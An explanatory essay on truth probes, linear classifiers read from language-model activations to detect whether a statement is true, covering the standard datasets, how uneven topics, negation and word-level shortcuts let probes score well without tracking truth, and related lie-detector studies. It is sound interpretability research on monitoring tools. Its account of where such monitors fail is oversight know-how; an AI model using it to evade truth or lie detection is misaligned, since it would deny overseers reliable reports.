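# Balancing topics in truth-probe datasets

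## Truth probes and the data they learn from

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and predicts whether the statement the model has just read is true. Language models sometimes produce false statements in fluent, confident prose, and in some of those cases other evidence suggests that the model has the correct information. A probe that detected truth from the model's internal state could flag these cases without relying on the model's output. But a classifier will use any difference between its true and false examples, and truth is seldom the only difference, so the meaning of a probe's score depends heavily on how its makers chose the statements.

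### Training and scoring a probe

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

Training a truth probe starts with a list of statements labeled true or false. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) follow the usual method. They feed the language model one statement at a time, for example "The city of Bhopal is in India.", and save the activation vector at one fixed layer over the last token. After a few hundred statements, they fit a classifier to the vectors and their labels, leaving the language model unchanged. A linear classifier amounts to a single direction in activation space, called a truth direction, with true statements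 towards one end and false ones towards the other.

The last token is the natural place to look because the model processes text from left to right, so the activation over "Bhopal" cannot depend on "India", which comes later. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also tested this. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt containing the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and saved all its activations. Then they pasted these, one at a time, into a run on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", and recorded how far the model's output moved from false towards true. The swap affected the output at the city name, at the last word of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark read their activations at the full stop. Over the last word, statements sometimes clustered by the word itself, with all those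 ending in "China" grouped together whether true or false.

The choice of layer is less settled. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the best layer depends on the kind of statement, so a result from one layer may not hold at another.

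Two linear classifiers do most of the work in this literature. Logistic regression looks for a vector of weights *w* that turns an activation *h* into a probability of truth, *p* = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure adjusts *w* until the probabilities agree with the labels as closely as possible. If *w* · *h* comes to 2 for the Bhopal sentence, the probe gives it a probability of 0.88; at −2 it would give 0.12. (Researchers usually subtract the average activation first, so that 0 falls in the middle of the data.)

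The difference-in-means probe needs no fitting. Its direction θ is the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁺, minus the mean activation of the false ones, μ⁻, so θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. If activations had only two numbers, and the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and the probe would score a statement by its first number alone. Marks and Tegmark, who call this a mass-mean probe, proposed it because of a weakness in logistic regression. When a feature unrelated to truth has a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference. This helps it classify statements but turns its direction away from the truth direction. Subtracting the means removes the feature instead, because it is equally common among true and false statements.

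Their intervention tests support this, at least for one model size. They took directions from statements about cities and added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it processed false Spanish translations. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently as true ones, the difference-in-means direction reached 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the gap almost vanished (0.58 against 0.55). But the averaging argument fails if the other feature is more common among the true statements than among the false ones, because the subtraction then leaves that feature in θ.

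A probe's accuracy is the share of statements it puts on the right side of a threshold. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, so it needs no threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. If a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 classifies two of the four correctly, for an accuracy of 0.5. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

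Accuracy and AUROC also differ on real data. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested a classifier on sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. At the last layer, its accuracy was 0.62 and its AUROC was 0.76. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.87 increased the accuracy to 0.71. An AUROC can also fall far below 0.5, which means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues found values near 0 at some early layers when they applied a probe for plain city statements to negated ones.

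A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred statements, sensible or not, so researchers score it on statements kept out of training. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on either the other 20% or the whole of a different dataset.

Testing a probe on held-out statements guards against memorisation but not against confounders, which are properties other than truth that predict the labels. A confounder is normally just as present in the held-out 20% as in the 80% used for training. For example, one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets compares numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so every sentence that begins "Ninety-nine is larger than" is true, and a classifier can predict many of the labels from the first word. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on counts of short runs of letters and words, without using a language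 model, and they reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons. A probe that scores 0.98 on this dataset therefore provides almost no evidence about the model. The text-only classifiers stayed near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's other datasets, which counts in those datasets' favour, but simple word counts don't reveal every confounder. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that a model usually assigns a higher probability to the text of true statements than to that of false ones, which is a confounder that word counts can miss.

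### The two collections

Most later work draws on two sets of statements from 2023, one by Azaria and Mitchell and one by Marks and Tegmark.

| Collection | Set | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Cities | 1,458 | "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" (true) |
| | Inventions | 876 | "Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language" (true) |
| | Chemical Elements | 930 | "Indium is in the Lanthanide group" (false) |
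| | Animals | 1,008 | "The llama has a diet of herbivore" (true) |
| | Companies | 1,200 | "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States" (true) |
| | Scientific Facts | 612 | "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density" (false) |
| Marks and Tegmark | cities | 1,496 | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) |
| | sp_en_trans | 354 | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) |
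| | larger_than | 1,980 | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false) |

Azaria and Mitchell used six separate topics so that they could train a classifier on five and test it on the sixth. For every topic except Scientific Facts, they started from a table, such as one that lists each chemical element with its atomic number, symbol and group. True statements pair an element with a value from its own row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and false ones use a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For Scientific Facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and dropped 48 statements that at least one of two human checkers had questioned. Their classifier was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. Its accuracy on the topic left out of training averaged 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA-2-7b.

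A topic in this collection can span more than one template. In *azaria mitchell*, a repost of the data on Hugging Face with some added variants, some rows under "cities" place a city in a country and others give its population. The random swaps also produce some very odd falsehoods. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original results closely but objected to statements like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would be unlikely to produce on its own. They add that some properties have few possible values. An element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, while there are many countries a city could be in, so the statements differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to truth.

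Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements and tighter controls. Their collection consists of small datasets, each with one template and one topic, so that little besides truth varies within a dataset. They chose facts that the models had very likely learned, since a probe might fail on an obscure fact only because the model had not learned it. For the cities dataset, they used cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false statement about which country each city is in. They chose the false countries so that a country's name did not reveal whether the statement was true. For the Spanish dataset, Marks, who speaks the language, deleted words with several possible translations. The datasets differ from one another in topic and form. Some contain statements with "not", and others join two statements with "and" or "or". The collection also includes messier datasets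 from earlier work, which Marks and Tegmark used only for testing.

Later researchers mostly recombine this material. Bürger and colleagues took cities and Spanish translations from Marks and Tegmark, and element symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries and scientific facts from Azaria and Mitchell, then added negated, compound and German versions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reuses their selection. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) uses the six original topics but keeps only statements that a smaller model classified correctly with a probability above 0.85. Sharing data makes results easy to compare, but it also means that a flaw in one dataset can reappear in many papers.

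### Three designs, two dangers

The simplest training set a researcher can build from such material uses one fact family, which is a set of statements about one kind of fact that share a template, such as "The city of X is in Y". Half of the statements are true. Another option adds the family's negations, so that "The city of Paris is in France" (true) comes with "The city of Paris is not in France" (false). Marks and Tegmark compared probes trained on each kind of dataset. They reasoned that a probe trained on both plain and negated statements should rely less on features that correlate positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones.

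The remaining design uses many topics and balances truth within each one, so that half the statements about cities are true, half the statements about elements are true, and so on. This is a stronger condition than making half the statements in the whole dataset true. It also differs from giving every topic the same number of statements, which Bürger and colleagues do so that no topic dominates. A dataset could have 200 statements on each of six topics, yet have mostly true statements on some topics and mostly false statements on others.

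The first of two problems arises when every statement is on the same topic. The probe may then learn something that tracks truth only on that topic. For cities, this might be how closely the model associates a city with a country, or something with no obvious name. Bürger and colleagues have evidence that such topic-specific features exist. They found two directions that carry most of the truth-related signal across all their topics, and removed both from the activations of city statements. True and false city statements still separated along some other direction. When they derived a direction from the remaining activations of plain and negated city statements together, it failed on other topics.

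A difference-in-means probe trained on a single topic cannot isolate a truth direction shared across topics. Suppose that, for statements about cities, moving from false to true shifts the activation by a general truth component *t* plus a component *f* that exists only for cities. The probe's direction is then *t* + *f*, and adding more city statements will not separate the two components, because they change together in every statement.

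The other danger arises only when there are several topics. If their shares of true statements differ, the probe may learn to tell the topics apart instead. With two topics of equal size, one 80% true and the other 20% true, a classifier that only identified the topic would be right 80% of the time. Activations also contain plenty of information that such a classifier could use. Bürger and colleagues found that the two general truth directions accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. They subtracted each topic's mean before their analysis to remove differences in subject and sentence structure.

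The share of true statements can differ between topics even in a carefully built dataset. One of Marks and Tegmark's test sets contains 4,450 claims on many subjects. They balanced it by removing surplus true statements from the set as a whole, which does not guarantee balance within each subject. Filtering for statements that a model gets right, as in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, could also unbalance topics if the model does better on the true statements in one topic and on the false ones in another.

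## How subject matter can stand in for truth

Suppose a dataset has 500 statements about cities, 80% of them true, and 500 about chemical elements, 20% of them true. Half of the 1,000 statements are true, but labeling every city statement true and every element statement false would be correct 80% of the time.

| Topic | True | False | The rule's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 400 | 100 | true | 400 |
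| Chemical elements | 100 | 400 | false | 400 |
| Whole dataset | 500 | 500 | | 800 |

A random split does not expose this rule. Among 200 held-out statements, about 80 of the 100 on cities and 20 of the 100 on elements are true, so the rule scores roughly 80% again. (Its AUROC, pooled over both topics, is also 0.8.)

The rule, which labels every city statement true and every element statement false, fails only when the mix of true and false statements within the topics changes. With 250 true and 250 false statements on each topic, its accuracy is 50%, because it gets only the true city statements and the false element statements right.

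### How much accuracy topic alone can provide

The same calculation works for any number of topics. Let *w*ₖ be the share of the dataset that belongs to topic *k*, and *p*ₖ the share of that topic's statements that are true. A rule that knows only the topic does best by giving each topic its more common label, so its accuracy is

*A* = Σ *w*ₖ · max(*p*ₖ, 1 − *p*ₖ).

For the cities and elements, *A* is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The formula can also be written as *A* = 0.5 + Σ *w*ₖ · |*p*ₖ − 0.5|, which shows why balancing true and false statements across the whole dataset is not enough. A surplus of true statements on one topic and a surplus of false ones on another cancel in the overall count, but both increase *A*. *A* falls to 0.5 only when half the statements on every topic are true.

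*A* has to be compared with the accuracy of giving every statement the same answer. If 80% of the statements in each topic were true, *A* would still be 0.8, but answering "true" every time would also score 0.8, so knowing the topic would add nothing. In the example, a constant answer scores 50%, and the other 30 points come from the topic. A probe with 85% accuracy would be only 5 points better than a rule that gives every statement about cities the same answer, whether it is true or false.

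### What happens to a difference-in-means probe

A topic rule could score 80%, but a probe would not necessarily learn it. For the difference-in-means probe, we can calculate the direction exactly under a simple model of the activations. Bürger and colleagues approximate each activation as the mean for its topic plus a truth term that changes sign with the label. For plain statements without "not", a true statement has the activation *m* + *t* and a false one *m* − *t*, where *m* is the topic's mean and *t* is the same for all topics.

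Write *c* for the mean of the city statements and *e* for the mean of the element statements, each taken midway between true and false. Of the 500 true statements, 80% are about cities and 20% about elements, and for the false ones it is the other way round. The two class means are therefore

μ⁺ = 0.8*c* + 0.2*e* + *t*

μ⁻ = 0.2*c* + 0.8*e* − *t*

and the probe's direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2*t* + 0.6(*c* − *e*).

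The second term points from elements to cities and has nothing to do with truth. If half the statements in each topic were true, *c* and *e* would each have the same weight in both means, so the term would vanish and θ would be 2*t*.

The term does more damage when the topics are farther apart. Suppose *t* has length 1, the topic means are 10 apart, and *c* − *e* is at right angles to *t*. Then θ has a truth part of length 2 and a topic part of length 6. Its cosine with *t* is 2/√(2² + 6²), or about 0.32, so the probe's direction is about 72 degrees away from the truth direction.

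A factor of ten may be somewhat high. With that factor, truth accounts for about 4% of the variance in the activations, whereas Bürger and colleagues' two general truth directions accounted for about 10% in theirs. If truth accounted for 10% in the example and topic for the rest, the distance between the means would be six times the length of *t*, and the cosine would be 0.49, which still makes for a poor truth direction.

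The probe performs worse than the cosine suggests. Suppose the researcher subtracts the average activation, as usual, and sets the threshold at zero. If the distance between the topic means is ten times the length of *t*, true city statements score 32 and false ones 28, while true element statements score −28 and false ones −32. The probe therefore labels every city statement true and every element statement false, exactly as the topic rule does.

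A much milder imbalance can have the same effect. If 55% of the city statements and 45% of the element statements were true, θ would be 2*t* + 0.1(*c* − *e*), and its cosine with *t* would be high, at 0.89. But true and false city statements would score 7 and 3, and true and false element statements would score −3 and −7, so the probe would still sort by topic. In this model, it sorts by truth only if between 48% and 52% of the city statements are true.

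The probe still scores true statements above false ones within each topic, so a separate threshold for each topic would recover the labels here. This would work less well on real activations, because statements about cities also differ from one another in many ways unrelated to truth, and a direction that consists mostly of *c* − *e* will pick up some of those differences as noise. Bürger and colleagues subtract each topic's mean before fitting, which removes the topic term from θ. But this requires knowing every statement's topic, and a statement on a new topic has no mean to subtract.

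### Why logistic regression is exposed too

In the example so far, *t* separates all 1,000 statements perfectly, so logistic regression, unlike the difference-in-means probe, can learn weights that follow *t* and ignore the topic. Two things can prevent this.

Logistic regression can inherit the topic term through the way it is fitted. Fitting usually starts with all weights at zero, where every statement gets a probability of 0.5. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the first step of gradient descent then goes exactly along μ⁺ − μ⁻, which includes the topic term. A strong penalty on large weights, which researchers often add to prevent overfitting, keeps the final weights close to this direction.

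Topic also helps predict whether a statement is true when the truth signal is noisy. From topic alone, the odds that a statement is true are 4 to 1 for cities and 1 to 4 for elements. The rule that best fits such data combines these odds with the evidence from *t*. On the log-odds scale, it adds 1.39 to the score of every city statement and subtracts 1.39 from that of every element statement. Logistic regression can produce this shift with a small weight along *c* − *e*, and it will because the shift improves the fit.

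An uneven dataset does more harm when the truth signal is weak. Suppose normally distributed noise blurs *t* so much that a probe using *t* alone would be right 70% of the time. The best rule combining *t* with topic scores 82% on the 80/20 dataset but only 59% on data balanced within topic, and it calls 79% of the false city statements true. If *t* alone would give 95%, the scores are 96% and 93.5%, so the topic does little harm. Uneven datasets therefore mislead most in early layers, in small models and for obscure facts, where weak signals are common. A researcher who compared the uneven and balanced training sets by their own test scores would also wrongly choose the uneven one, since 82% is higher than 70%.

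### Names and words

The groups can be narrower than cities and elements. Statements that contain the word "India" also form a group, and their activations share whatever the model computes from that word. If most of these statements are true in the training data, a probe can gain accuracy by learning the name. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which a probe reaches a high score by memorising word identities. Researchers check for it with control tasks, in which each word gets a random label, so a probe can do well only by memorising.

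The formula for *A* applies to names as well as topics, but names form much smaller groups, in which the share of true statements varies more by chance. If every statement has an even chance of being true, a rule that uses only the topic will, on average, get about 52% of its training statements right when the topic has 500 of them. For a name that occurs in eight statements, a rule that uses only the name will average 64%. Marks and Tegmark's choice of false countries guards against this in the full dataset, but not in each random split.

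This can push a probe's accuracy below chance. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Marks (2024) asked whether language models represent arbitrary combinations of two features. One comment on the post reports a rerun of the experiments on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with its weights shuffled, which should destroy anything the model had learned about geography. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 80% of the city statements and 80% of their negations, and tested on the rest. Its accuracy at telling true from false should have been about 50%, but it was lower. Another participant asked how a sensible classifier could do worse than chance.

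The reply gave "India" as an example of what might have happened. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true and five false. If the random split puts five true and three false statements into the training data, the two left for testing are both false, and a probe that has learned to associate "India" with truth gets both wrong. Because the full dataset is balanced for each name, any surplus of true statements in the training data leaves an equal surplus of false ones in the test data. A rule based on names alone can therefore never do better than 50% on the test data, and it does worse whenever the split is uneven.

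This dataset has the required balance, since each city statement comes with a negation that contains the same names and has the opposite label. The explanation is therefore plausible, but the discussion does not fully test it. A further experiment used 10,000 inputs to check that accuracies far below chance did not appear with more data. But those inputs were a different kind of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of names from the effects of other changes. One participant proposed a more direct test: drawing the training and test sets independently from the full dataset, allowing repeats.

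Better evidence for the mechanism comes from brain imaging. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with four runs and two conditions, A and B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so the order is balanced over the whole experiment. Suppose the measurements depend only on the order, with 10 for every first trial and 20 for every second one. A classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth mislabels every test trial. If A came first in the test run, it came second in two of the three training runs, so the classifier has learned that high values mean A, but the high value in the test run belongs to B.

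An ordinary comparison of the two conditions shows no difference, because both have the values 10, 10, 20 and 20. Görgen and colleagues also demonstrate the effect in real data from multiple subjects. They say that adding subjects or runs does not remove it, but that many more data points per run would help.

A researcher who sees an accuracy well below 50% knows that something is wrong. Uneven topics are harder to notice because they can raise the score. In the 80/20 dataset, the test statements are uneven in the same direction as the training statements, so the shortcut improves accuracy and the probe appears to work.

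### A precedent from language inference

In 2018, researchers found a similar problem in datasets for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For SNLI, the largest of the early datasets, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every photo caption. Since the answer depends on how the two sentences relate, a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing.

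Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained such a classifier on ten datasets. On SNLI, its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It clearly beat this baseline on six of the ten datasets. Poliak and colleagues traced part of the effect to "give-away" words by computing, for each word, the share of sentences containing it that have a given label. This share is *p*ₖ in the formula above, with a word in place of a topic.

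In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) got 67.0% on SNLI with a classifier based only on words and pairs of neighbouring words. Workers often used words like "nobody" and "never" when writing contradictions. The word "cat" also pointed to a contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs and mentioning a cat was an easy way to write something false about them. In that case, a subject predicted a label because of how people had produced the examples.

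The clues also inflated the scores of systems that read both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test data into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. One of the best systems of the time was 93.4% accurate on the first group and 72.7% accurate on the second. Part of this gap may come from the second group being harder for other reasons, but the gap suggests that the overall accuracy of 86.5% overstated how well the system could compare two sentences.

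Two further findings apply directly to truth datasets. Variety alone did not solve the problem. MultiNLI, a later dataset, drew on fiction, letters and other genres, but Poliak and colleagues' classifier still scored about 56% on it, against a baseline of 35%. Deleting the easy examples did not reliably solve it either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a new clue. They suggest balancing such features across the labels instead, and a dataset balanced within topic does this for subject matter.

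Generating examples with a language model does not prevent classifiers from relying on shortcuts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers without access to the premise also do well on datasets that language models wrote. Some truth datasets include statements generated by language models, such as the scientific facts that Azaria and Mitchell obtained from ChatGPT.

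### Whether it has happened to truth probes

No published work appears to have shown that a particular truth probe scored well because true statements were more common in some topics than in others. The evidence is indirect. With such an imbalance, a probe could score above chance by detecting topic alone, and activations contain enough information about topic for it to do so.

The closest parallel is *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which trains probes on a language model's activations to predict how well an essay's writer knows a language. The essays come from several collections, and the paper names the link between collection and topic as a confounder. It therefore tests the probes on collections left out of training, where, as its title states, they fail to generalise. Collections can differ in more than topic, so the failure can't be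 attributed to subject matter alone.

The most relevant method for truth probes is the one in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which builds test sets where truth and a suspected confounder run in opposite directions. It does this for text probability and for confounders related to roles and instructions, but not for topics. A topic version would be easy to make. If 20% of the city statements and 80% of the element statements were true, the accuracy of the rule from the start of this section would fall from 80% to 20%, while a probe that relied on truth would keep its score.

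Some published results are fairly safe from this objection, such as Azaria and Mitchell's 83% accuracy with LLaMA-2-7B on topics left out of training. A probe that had learned only to tell topics apart would treat all statements on a new topic more or less alike, so its accuracy could not rise far above the share of the more common label. The objection does apply to scores from random splits of several pooled topics. Readers can check those scores against *A* only if the researchers publish the share of true statements for each topic.

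## What negating one family of facts controls and what it leaves open

When a dataset covers a single topic, a probe cannot improve its accuracy by telling topics apart. The dataset can still contain other shortcuts. Adding the negation of every statement removes several of them, as in the city statements that Marks and Tegmark wrote.

In their plain dataset, neither the city nor the country alone predicts the label, but the two names together predict it perfectly. Statements pairing Baghdad with Iraq are always true, and those pairing Baghdad with China are always false.

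Negation breaks this link by pairing "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" (true) with "The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq" (false), and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false) with "The city of Baghdad is not in China" (true). Each pair of names appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, and half of the statements with "not" are true. A rule that uses only the names, or only the presence of "not", therefore scores exactly 50%. To do better, a classifier has to combine the two, because a statement is true if the names belong together and "not" is absent, or if they don't belong together and "not" is present. No linear classifier that sees only which words occur can express that rule.

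### Probes that never saw a negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed what can go wrong without negations. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for the 60-layer LLaMA 30b and added 10,000 statements about capitals as a seventh topic. When they trained on six topics and tested on the remaining one, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and layer. Almost all of these statements were affirmative.

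They then negated some of the scientific facts and some of the company statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes on those. About half of the statements in each negated set are true, so chance accuracy is about 0.5.

| Test set | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Negated facts | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
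| Negated facts, after adding negated companies to the training data | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Negated companies | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Negated companies, after adding negated facts to the training data | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

Before the additions, five of the six results on negated statements are below chance. If "not" had only made the probes' answers random, their accuracy would have been about 0.5. An accuracy of 0.373 means that they relied on a feature whose relation to truth reverses in negated statements. They must also have relied on something else, because a probe that used only the reversing feature at layer 52 would probably have got about 81% of the negated facts wrong, for an accuracy near 0.19.

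Adding negated statements from the other topic raised every score, but only to between 0.526 and 0.629. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth. But the second experiment is a weak test of what negation can do. The 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of a training set with more than 16,000 affirmative statements, so a classifier could fit the data well while almost ignoring the negated ones. The training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements, with the opposite labels.

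These probes failed despite being trained on six or seven topics. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that might coincide with truth in such data, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". Adding negated statements rules out the first but does little to rule out the second, because people who know where Baghdad is also believe that it is not in China.

### Close association

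Marks and Tegmark suggest that the reversing feature might be how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. A language model could represent this without representing whether the statement about them is true. Close association goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. For example, "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false but contains the same closely associated names.

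Suppose activations contain both a truth component of length *g* and an association component of length *a*, at right angles to each other. Moving from false to true then shifts an affirmative statement by the truth component plus the association component, and a negated statement by the truth component minus the association component. The cosine of the angle between these two shifts is

cos = (*g*² − *a*²) / (*g*² + *a*²).

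If the association component is much longer than the truth component, the cosine is close to −1, and a probe trained on affirmative statements ranks negated ones backwards. If the two components are equally long, the cosine is 0 and the probe is no use on negated statements. If the truth component is three times as long as the association component, the cosine is 0.8 and the probe should transfer well.

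LLaMA-2-13B appears to go through all of these stages as it processes a statement. Marks and Tegmark plotted its activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In early layers, affirmative and negated city statements separate into true and false along opposite directions. The two directions then rotate to right angles, and in later layers they line up. Marks and Tegmark interpret this as the model first computing something like close association and later a more abstract feature that tracks truth in both kinds of statement. The plots fit this interpretation but don't prove it, because any feature that reverses with "not" would produce the same sequence.

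Model size has a similar effect. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*" separate along opposite directions, while in LLaMA-2-70B they separate along the same one. The reversing feature here is plausibly whether the first number is larger. In the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, statements cluster by surface features such as the presence of "eighty".

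Bürger and colleagues estimated both components directly by regression on statements from several topics. Along their general truth direction, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not", with an AUROC of 0.98. Along their polarity-sensitive direction, the AUROC is close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, even on topics they left out of the estimate. The reversing feature therefore extends beyond cities, which explains why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes could learn it from six topics at once. A direction fitted to affirmative statements alone mixes the general and polarity-sensitive directions.

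Not every pair of opposites involves this feature. Bürger and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, true and false statements separate only along the general direction for both kinds of number comparison, so the model does not seem to treat "smaller" as a negated "larger".

### Transfer with and without opposites

If the reversing feature causes the failures, training on statements together with their opposites should help. Marks and Tegmark found that it did, on average, when they tested probes on their other datasets. For cities, most of the gain came from one test set, the negated Spanish translations, so seeing "not" in training helped mainly with other statements that contain "not". For number comparisons, adding the "smaller than" statements also improved the average, although none of the other datasets resemble them. The number result is better evidence that training on opposites removes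 an unwanted feature from the probe's direction.

The city result also has an exception. In LLaMA-2-70B, the difference-in-means probe trained on cities and their negations classified statements poorly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

Their intervention tests on Spanish translations give a different picture again. On the scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch), adding difference-in-means directions on false statements, or subtracting them on true ones, had these effects:

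| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

For cities, adding negations strengthened the effect in every column, including in the 70B model, where the same probe was a poor classifier. For number comparisons, adding opposites made the effect much weaker in the 13B model and hardly changed it in the 70B model. Yet the probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified the Spanish translations more accurately. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and leave it unexplained. The result shows that a direction can classify statements well without being the one the model uses most to produce its answer.

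Bürger and colleagues ran a similar comparison on LLaMA3-8B. A direction learned from affirmative city statements separated true from false scientific statements, but not their negations. When the training data also included negated city statements, the direction worked on negated statements too and became better at separating statements joined by "and" or "or". Adding such compound statements brought little further improvement.

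### A table of signs

A table of signs shows what negation can and cannot distinguish, which none of these papers sets out in one place. Each statement has three signs, for truth (+ true, − false), polarity (+ affirmative, − negated) and topic (+ cities, − a second topic, here chemical elements). Multiplying two signs gives another feature that a probe could learn. For example, truth × polarity is + for true affirmative and false negated statements, which are exactly the statements whose names are closely associated.

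| Statement | Truth | Polarity | Topic | Truth × polarity | Truth × topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative, true | + | + | + | + | + |
| Cities, affirmative, false | − | + | + | − | − |
| Cities, negated, true | + | − | + | − | + |
| Cities, negated, false | − | − | + | + | − |
| Elements, affirmative, true | + | + | − | + | − |
| Elements, affirmative, false | − | + | − | − | + |
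| Elements, negated, true | + | − | − | − | − |
| Elements, negated, false | − | − | − | + | + |

A researcher who trains only on affirmative city statements has only the top two rows, where truth, truth × polarity and truth × topic all have the same signs. In experimental design, these three are called aliased, meaning that no amount of such data can separate them.

Adding the negated city statements brings in two more rows, in which truth and truth × polarity disagree. Truth and truth × topic still agree in all four rows, and disagree only once the second topic is added. Adding affirmative statements about elements instead of negated ones about cities would separate truth from truth × topic but not from truth × polarity. Levinstein and Herrmann's original probes had the same limitation, since their training data covered six topics but contained almost no negations.

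The table assumes that the probe is trained with labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without them. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains the probe to give the two members probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. A probe that tracks truth meets this requirement, but so does one that tracks polarity, giving 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one.

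To prevent this, CCS first subtracts the average activation of each group. Levinstein and Herrmann did this and also divided by the standard deviations, but at LLaMA 30b's last layer their probe's output still averaged 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy on truth was 0.552. When Marks and Tegmark trained CCS probes on their own pairs, the probes transferred about as well as difference-in-means probes in the larger LLaMA-2 models, so the failure isn't inevitable.

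### Do models represent such combinations?

Aliasing matters only if the activations contain something like truth × topic for the probe to learn. Multiplying the signs of truth and topic gives their logical XOR ("one or the other but not both") with the sign flipped. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks tested whether a probe can detect such combinations in LLaMA-2-13B and expected that it usually could not.

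He put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement then had three features: its speaker, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Linear probes could read every XOR of these features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements, including the XOR of the speaker and "not", which the model has no obvious reason to compute. One commenter who tried a similar experiment with product reviews and a different model reported accuracy above 90% for the individual features but at most 75% for their XOR.

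Marks concluded that even a feature that is constant across the training data can influence a probe. Suppose every training statement is about geography. If the model also represents truth XOR geography, the probe will pick up that direction along with truth, because each determines the other in this data. In principle, a researcher would therefore need training data that vary in every feature the model represents linearly. Topic is only one of these features, and nobody has a complete list.

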